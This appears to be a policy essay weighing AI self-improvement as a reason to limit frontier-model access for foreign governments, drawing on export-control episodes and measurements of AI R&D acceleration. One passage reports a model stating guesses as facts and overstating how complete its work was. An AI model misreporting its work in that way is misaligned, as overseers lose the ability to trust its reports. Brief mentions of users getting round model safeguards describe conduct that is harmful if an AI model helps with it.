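# Self-improvement as a reason to restrict AI technology transfer to foreign governments

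## The argument and the terms it uses

American companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, and the US government can decide which foreigners may use them. One possible reason to refuse access is that AI models now help build new ones. A state that shares a frontier model with a foreign government may therefore also be giving it a means of developing AI faster. Some people conclude that the state should not share the model.

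In 2026, the San Francisco AI company Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, one of a new group of models that find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists. Before the NATO summit in Ankara that July, European governments were pressing for access so that they could defend their networks, and Washington decided who got it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. An American official might be happy for an ally to defend its networks but still object to giving it such a model. The official's concern would be that a model that can search a large body of code for flaws can also write the code for training a new model, so the ally, or somebody the ally lets in, could use it to build a better one.

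This official is invented. The reasons that American officials did give in 2026 were different ones, and they come up below.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the official's objection has five premises:

1. A capable model speeds up AI research, meaning the work of designing, training and testing AI models, engineering included.
2. Access to the model passes that speed-up to the recipient.
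3. The speed-up reaches a rival and narrows the leader's lead.
4. A faster rival is a harm.
5. Restriction prevents this harm at a cost worth paying.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Premise 2 fails for an ally with almost no compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models), because that ally gets little research speed-up from anything. If the rival already has an equally good model, restriction prevents nothing, so premise 5 fails even if the first four are true.

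More often a premise holds to some degree, and then the degree matters a lot. Suppose a frontier model doubles the pace of its own developer's research, a research speed-up of 2. A foreign developer with fewer chips for trying out ideas gets a speed-up of only 1.5 from the same model, and could already get 1.3 from the best alternative available to it. The counterfactual uplift, which is what the shared model adds beyond that alternative, is the step from 1.3 to 1.5. Over a year, the foreign developer does 18 ordinary months of work instead of between 15 and 16, a gain of a little over two months. These numbers are made up, but in general the counterfactual uplift is smaller than the headline speed-up suggests, even before considering whether the recipient is a rival.

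Even if the approved government is not the rival, access or knowledge can pass from it to someone the leader never approved, whether by choice, through carelessness or through spying. This is called onward leakage, and for a close ally it is probably the main way premise 3 could come true. American export officials assess similar "diversion risks", a phrase that Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes from an official letter about Anthropic's models.

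The lead in premise 3 also needs a measure, and two are in use. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's current best. The capability gap is how many months of progress, at a fixed ordinary pace, separate the rival's best model from the leader's. The two measures differ once AI speeds up research. If the leader has been progressing at twice the ordinary pace, a rival with a calendar lag of six months has a capability gap of twelve months.

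### How much self-improvement the argument needs

People use "self-improvement" for claims of different strength. The weakest is that AI assists human researchers by writing code and running experiments, while people decide what to try. A stronger claim is that each generation of models speeds up work on the next by more than the previous generation did. The strongest is that AI builds its successor without people, and the successor then does the same. Only this last claim describes recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

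Analysts tend to treat the three as points on a line. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, calls recursive self-improvement a spectrum. At one end are ordinary tasks such as writing code, for which laboratories have used AI for years. At the other is "full RSI", which the firm considers not yet possible but perhaps near. Other writers use the term more loosely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he wrote had been the main cause of drastically faster progress since about the summer (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That is closest to the middle claim. Two months later he proposed speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), so he applies the term both to a process that has already begun and to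 one he wants the law to stop.

The argument for restriction depends only on the weakest claim. In the earlier example, the foreign developer's speed-up rose from 1.3 to 1.5. Even if it stays at 1.5 permanently, with people in charge of every experiment, the developer still gains about two months in every year that it has the model.

The mechanism is ordinary engineering. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei described how laboratories keep finding "compute multipliers", ideas that achieve the same result with less computing. With a multiplier of 2, a coding test score that used to cost $10 million to reach costs $5 million. Most multipliers are small, around 1.2, but he guessed in January 2025 that the overall gain had reached about a factor of four a year. Companies then spend the savings on more capable models. Premise 1 requires only an assistant that helps people find these ideas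 sooner.

The stronger claims change how much a given lead is worth. If each advance speeds up the next, a few months' head start could grow into a lead that a rival never closes, and premise 4 becomes far more serious. Rhodium Group describes the American debate over technology controls as a disagreement about this point. Anthropic and others think the United States has a limited window in which to use its advantage in compute. Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is among those who regard recursive self-improvement as one more step in the normal course of AI development. Huang's view is compatible with premise 1. People on his side object instead to premise 5, because they expect tighter controls to hasten China's self-reliance and forfeit the chance to keep China dependent on American compute.

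An official who cites runaway AI as a reason to withhold a good coding model is claiming more than the argument requires. But in the modest version, premise 1 is true even if AI speeds up research by a factor of only 1.05, and a speed-up that small justifies almost no restriction.

### Other reasons for withholding the same model

Governments and companies withhold models for reasons unrelated to AI research. A recipient might use the model for cyberattacks or weapons, the developer may want to protect its product from copying, or there may not be enough compute to serve more users.

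The American decisions of 2026 rested, as far as officials or press reports explained them, on reasons like these:

- In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to about 70 more companies, on grounds of security and compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials thought that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, as The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* relates. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement that appears in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).
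- In June the government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The order gave no reason, but it cited powers over civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The reported triggers were that unauthorised parties had got into restricted models and that users could sometimes get round the safeguards on public ones (Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*). Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, later said that the aim had been to keep infrastructure safe (Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).
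- In September the White House asked for a hold on sharing new models with British testers until American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By 11 October it had reportedly reversed that decision (Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

None of these is the worry that the model would help somebody build a better model.

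Every worry about misuse would apply to a model that was very good at breaking into networks but useless for AI research. The self-improvement argument would not apply, because the model would not help any laboratory work faster. Giving it to an ally with a large AI industry would therefore be no more worrying than giving it to an ally with none.

By contrast, a model that plans excellent training experiments but cannot hack anything is of no use to the ally's cyber agency or a criminal gang. The concern is a recipient with the chips and staff to train large models, even if its intentions are peaceful. The two models also need different safeguards, because a filter that blocks attack code would make the hacking model safer to share but would not reduce the risk from the research model.

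Real frontier models are good at both security work and AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that general-purpose models will get better at security work as their basic reasoning improves, and AI research presumably draws on much the same reasoning and coding skill. An official facing a request may therefore worry about both. The reason for a refusal still matters, because an ally's promise never to attack anyone addresses only the worry about security work.

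Commercial protection is harder to separate because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A company has a commercial interest in stopping this, and a government may also want to stop it because it helps a rival catch up. Distillation copies what the leader's model can already do, whereas using the model for research helps the recipient make new things faster. But distillation can also speed up research, because a developer that distils a model good at AI research gets its own research assistant, which the leader cannot switch off.

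### What a country can transfer, and what export control covers

"AI technology transfer" covers at least five things:

- **Chips:** the specialised processors on which developers train and run models.
- **Remote compute:** rented time on chips that stay in somebody else's data centre.
- **Remote model access:** use of a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud company's computers.
- **Model weights:** the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can run and alter it without the developer.
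- **Training know-how:** the methods, code and experience that go into making a model.

The main legal tool for restricting any of these is export control, a law requiring a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system for civilian technology. Exports there include some transfers within the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export", because the person can take the knowledge with them when they leave. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

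The June 2026 order shows how broadly this can apply. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to the two models, including its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

Export control law may not cover remote access. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that export control has long applied to software. With remote access, however, the software never leaves the developer's computers, and the user only sends questions and receives answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog doubts that the order fits the rules, because it was aimed at the models themselves rather than any particular output, and the Commerce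 Department's export bureau had said that merely potential access is not a release of technology. Rented chips raised a similar problem, since American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use until November 2026, when a new rule restricted Chinese developers' renting of American compute in overseas data centres. Premise 5 assumes a restriction that the government can lawfully impose and enforce, and for some items on the list it has only just acquired one.

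### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This is the strongest of the three claims about self-improvement, and it does not involve rivalry between states.

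Sixty years later, Amodei applied the argument to states in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models had just led many people to doubt that American chip controls were working. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models for a time. Since AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a world would last. The essay is about chips, and Amodei expressly took no position on reports that Chinese developers were gaining from access to Western models through distillation.

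Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes Chinese laboratories' closeness to American ones partly to talent and partly to two workarounds. The laboratories get American chips by smuggling or through data centres abroad, and they gain illicit access to American models, which they distil and also use "as tools to accelerate their own AI R&D". This last use extends the self-improvement argument from chips to the models themselves. The paper offers little support for it. It cites a prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of servers as evidence of smuggling and admissions by people in the Chinese industry as evidence of distillation, but gives no figure for how much the research use contributes. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories for customers. The claim is still plausible, because a model that writes good code for one laboratory will write it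 for another.

A further reason for restrictions emerged in the autumn. If full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, as Amodei now held, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Rhodium Group presents this as a case for the tightest possible controls. On this reasoning, a speed-up in a rival's research would matter even to an American government that did not want to race.

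All of this concerns China. Amodei's essay counted America's allies among those who would hold the lead, and Anthropic's paper recommended that Washington both restrict Chinese access and promote American AI abroad. The hypothetical official who refuses a NATO ally is extending the argument to a recipient neither text applied it to, and has to show separately that the ally would use the model for AI research and that the results would reach a rival.

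## How much AI models speed up the building of their successors

Premise 1, that a capable model speeds up AI research, is true at least at Anthropic, the company with the best public evidence. Anthropic released figures on its own work in June 2026, and an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks examining the company that autumn. Together, their results suggest that AI makes research there a little less than twice as fast. Single tasks have sped up far more, and figures for them are easily mistaken for the speedup in research as a whole.

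### What Anthropic measured

In *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up machines and overseeing training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. They find that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is strong at carrying out both kinds of work but much weaker at choosing goals.

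In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI's share of coding is rising at other laboratories too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for new code at Google.

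Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the clean-up was useful but did not save four years of work.

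In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, compared with having no AI model, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since respondents may not have thought hard about the question's wording and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

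Outsiders were more critical of such surveys. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that its staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more favorable to surveys, which it says may be the best tool available for models the public cannot use. It criticizes Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold productivity gain while leaving too much about it unclear, and says a real gain of that size would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

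Anthropic also runs objective tests. It asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

The figure of 52 measures how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude works. It also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Experts have presumably already removed most of the inefficiency from the code that trains a frontier model. Still, results can be fairly compared over time because the task stayed the same. In under a year, the models went from somewhat below what a skilled person achieves in half a day to far above it.

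In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

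Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. A laboratory would probably accept the extra hours, because agents work in parallel and $18,000 is cheap for a research result. More seriously, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a high score on a small version of a problem does not necessarily mean that an automated researcher has found something the laboratory can use.

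The last of Anthropic's tests concerns judgement. The company reviewed real work sessions from January to March 2026 and picked out 129 moments when a researcher had pursued a direction that sent the session off course. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

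In all of these moments, the human had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Comparing a model with a researcher over an ordinary day therefore requires knowing how often researchers go wrong. If they go wrong on one decision in ten, the two results imply that the model has the better idea about a quarter of the time. Researchers would have to go wrong on about two decisions in three for the model to have the better idea half the time.

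A model that loses most of these contests can still be useful, because the researcher can ignore it. But it would do badly if left to choose its own direction for weeks.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose that a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. The whole has become about 3.6 times faster, although most of it became 10 times faster. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by

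1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

AI models can greatly speed up an employee's core tasks while speeding up the laboratory as a whole only modestly. If two thirds of the work at a laboratory goes four times faster and the rest stays at the same speed, the laboratory as a whole goes twice as fast.

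Anthropic has run into this effect. As engineers across the company pushed more code, human review became a bottleneck. Staff also came up with many more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. And experiments still need machine time, which faster coding doesn't reduce.

However, the slow part of the work can shrink. Anthropic responded to the review problem with an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. The company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. If AI takes over half of what was slow in the example above, so that 90 of the 100 days go ten times faster, the overall speed-up rises from 3.6 to 5.3. If 99 of the days go ten times faster, it rises to 9.2. Automating the last few tasks that only people can do therefore adds more speed than automating the first few did. A laboratory's research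 could accelerate for a while just because AI takes over a growing share of the tasks, even if it gets no faster at the ones it already does.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work, and the eightfold rise in code suggests that they did not. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considered the case where each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. An engineer who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double the amount of code, even if coding became instant. An eightfold increase would be possible only if coding used to take up at least seven eighths of the day.

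More likely, engineers now write more code for each hour of thinking because code takes less effort to write. They try ideas that weren't worth the effort before and fix problems they used to leave alone. This extra code is useful, though presumably less so per line than the code they would have written anyway. The real gain should therefore lie somewhere between what a strict bottleneck allows and the factor of eight. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling, and it is hard to narrow the estimate much further by counting code.

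### An outside estimate of the whole speed-up

A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

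METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

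Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times at the low end of METR's plausible range and 2.6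 times at the high end.

A research speed-up of 1.8 is probably the best single figure for premise 1 at the end of 2026, but it has three limitations. METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when staff already had weaker models, and a comparison with having no AI would give a higher figure. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, which AI does best. The figure also measures the combined effect of all the AI that Anthropic's staff use, while an official deciding whether to share a particular model would want to know the effect of that model alone.

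Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check whether they agree with METR's.

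Anthropic's public position has been more cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to AI. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that neither had happened, and that the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

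That conclusion was a close call. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the report expressed less confidence, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

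By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likewise objected when Anthropic decided in November that its newest model did not meet the threshold (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

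Although the dispute affects Anthropic's safety commitments, which depend on where the threshold is, it matters little for technology transfer, because a speed-up of 1.97 is worth almost exactly as much to a recipient as one of 2.

There is wider agreement that AI cannot yet build its successors alone. In CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests, a model is given a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. In daily use, the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and kept trying things that were not working. In observations from 23 September, published in November, METR (2026) judged the next version, Mythos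 5.2, a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Whether the gains compound

A speed-up of 1.8 could stay at 1.8 or lead to 2.5 and then to 4, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI does more research, but later discoveries take more work because the easy ones come first.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) puts the two effects into a simple model. The model assumes that AI can already do everything a remote worker at a leading AI company does, and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work done with a given amount of compute. The key number, *r*, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort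 to date doubles.

One can then work out how long each doubling of efficiency takes compared with the one before:

1. If one doubling of effort yields *r* doublings of efficiency, then a single doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Since cumulative effort grows by this factor every time, the new effort needed for each doubling is also 2^(1/*r*) times what the previous doubling needed.
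3. AI does the research and runs on a fixed number of chips. When its efficiency doubles, the amount of research it does per month doubles too.
4. Time is effort divided by pace, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

After each doubling, twice as much research happens per month. With *r* = 1.2, the next doubling needs about 1.78 times as much effort as the one before, so it takes 0.89 times as long. With *r* = 0.7, it needs about 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long. With *r* = 1, it needs twice as much effort, so every doubling takes the same time.

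The difference between 0.89 and 1.35 builds up quickly. If the first doubling takes twelve months (an invented figure), the next few go as follows:

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if *r* = 1.2 | Months if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.7 | 16.2 |
| Third | 9.5 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 39.4 |
| All five | 48 | 119 |

The same 32-fold improvement takes four years in one case and almost ten in the other.

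Automating research could speed up progress even if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson argue that, soon after AI can do all the research work, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. Progress would jump to a much faster pace, then gradually slow down if *r* is below 1 or keep accelerating if it is above 1.

To estimate *r*, one divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to run the best image recognition systems at a constant quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers in the field had doubled every 18 months, *r* would be 18/15, or 1.2. If it had doubled every 10.5 months, *r* would be 0.7. These researcher growth rates are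 invented, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on a headcount that nobody recorded carefully.

Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. That would put *r* above 1, so in their model progress would keep accelerating. They think the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even on the same chips.

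Later work has not settled the question. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from below 1 to above it, and they are very uncertain because the available measures of both effort and results are poor.

Another difficulty is that researchers' compute grew along with their numbers. If past discoveries depended on ever larger experiments, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would make fewer of them than the historical record suggests, and the relevant *r* would be lower. Eth and Davidson take seriously both this objection and the months it can take to train a new model. They answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a laboratory can fit more of them onto the same chips. Chan and colleagues think that compute bottlenecks and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations could dampen the acceleration,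 but still find at least some speed-up plausible.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to a more dramatic conclusion that people draw from such models. His starting equation is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is the AI's capability and *k* is a constant. His *r* is an exponent and differs from Eth and Davidson's, although both have their threshold at 1. If *A* stands for software efficiency, an *r* of 1.2 in their model corresponds to an exponent of about 1.17 in his, and 0.7 corresponds to about 0.57. (The conversion is 2 − 1/*r*.)

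If the exponent in this equation is above 1, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. In the table's left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally, but he thinks the equation is also misleading well before that point, because it treats improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI system has to design a successor, and somebody has to train it, before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

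If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to build, however short, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability never becomes infinite. It could become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough. Ord illustrates this with an old model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. In practice, the time needed for a training run would stop shrinking long before it approached zero.

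This makes the most extreme scenario less likely, but growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time if each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last. A country that stayed one generation behind a rival would then fall further behind in capability with each generation.

According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration of AI R&D. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

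But one year of faster progress, estimated at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, is too little evidence to distinguish an *r* of 1.2 from an *r* of 0.7. The model also assumes that AI does all of a laboratory's research, which is not yet true at Anthropic. Some of the acceleration so far probably comes from AI taking over more of the tasks, which would speed up research for a time whatever the value of *r*. The middle claim about self-improvement, that each generation speeds up the next by more than the previous one did, is therefore plausible but unproven.

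### How AI researchers divide

People who build AI systems also disagree about this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement.

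Participants disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to get there, and their views largely depended on where they worked. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Across both groups, fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

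Both sides offered explanations for the disagreement. Company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crackpot. Sceptics added that the companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. All of these explanations are probably partly true, which makes it hard to treat either group as neutral experts.

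The numbers should not carry much weight as a poll. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal connections, so people who take the idea seriously are probably overrepresented. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence above existed. Some participants proposed tracking the length of software tasks that AI can complete on its own. They put that length at one to two hours at the time and suggested 40 hours as a milestone. By mid-2026, METR had measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of its tests.

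The distinction between carrying out research and choosing what to research has held up better. It fits Anthropic's tests, where the models did extremely well on fixed goals but lost most contests against researchers who had chosen well. Favaro and Clark accept that judgement is the main thing the models lack, but doubt that it matters as much as critics think. In their view, ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well.

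This is a good reply to the claim that AI cannot speed up research without brilliant ideas, but a weaker one to doubts that the speed-up will keep growing. If people still have to choose the direction of research, then by Amdahl's law the time they take will eventually limit how fast research can go.

### Measurements that could narrow the range

Much of this uncertainty comes from a lack of data that companies could collect. Chan and colleagues point out that the existing evidence consists mainly of benchmarks, that these mostly cover software engineering, and that nobody knows how directly a higher score translates into faster research. They propose fourteen metrics, several of which bear on premise 1:

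- **Controlled trials** would randomly assign research tasks to people working with AI or without it, and so measure how much faster a task really goes.
- **Records of researchers' time** would show which parts of the job still occupy people.
- **The capital share of research spending** would show how far companies are replacing salaries with compute.
- **Headcount and the distribution of compute** would show whether a company is changing how it does research, and outsiders can partly estimate both from public sources.

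The first two together would provide most of the inputs to the Amdahl formula, since trials estimate how much faster a task becomes and time records indicate what share of the work speeds up. Neither would measure *r*. To estimate it, a laboratory might have to give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare how much each discovers, which is expensive and slow.

Trials also take considerable effort, and companies have commercial reasons to keep the results private, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up systems for confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry. An official deciding about a particular ally would learn even more from a trial that compared researchers using the frontier model with researchers using the best model the ally could get elsewhere, instead of with researchers who have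 no AI. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

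## What each kind of access gives a foreign developer

Anthropic's research speed-up of about 1.8 depends on its models, but also on its large amounts of compute, its private training methods and its staff's years of experience with what goes wrong. So premise 2, that access passes the speed-up to the recipient, can be only partly true of any single transfer. A recipient with few chips gains little from getting a model. Learning the training methods may help a recipient a lot, even if it never uses the model.

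### From a testing visit to the training recipe

The table runs roughly from the kind of access that hands over least to the kind that hands over most.

| Kind of access | Use for AI research | What the provider can see | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short testing by a government safety institute | A few weeks' help for a small team | Requests and answers, unless the tests are confidential | It ends by itself |
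| Ordinary remote access | Coding, debugging and advice for individual researchers | Requests and answers, if it keeps them | Yes |
| High-volume remote access | Many research agents at once, or enough outputs for distillation | The same, plus patterns across accounts | Yes, but the recipient keeps the outputs |
| Permission to fine-tune | An assistant fitted to the recipient's own code | The training examples too | Yes, but the recipient keeps the examples |
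| Weights in the recipient's data centre | All of the above, limited only by compute | Nothing, unless it controls the machines | No |
| Training methods and know-how | Better models of the recipient's own | Nothing | No |

A safety institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Its staff could in principle use the model to write training code instead. In the earlier example, where a shared model raised a foreign developer's speed-up from 1.3 to 1.5, six weeks of access would gain a whole laboratory about eight days of ordinary work. A team of testers that trains no frontier models would gain almost nothing, except perhaps some knowledge of how to get the best out of a model, which is minor compared with the value of the testing.

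Ordinary remote access gives a foreign developer the assistant described in premise 1. A researcher abroad can ask the model to write an experiment or work out why a training run crashed. The provider can read these exchanges only if it stores them, and it has agreements not to store them for some business customers. Institutions linked to adversary states have abused such agreements to get around controls on biological research, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

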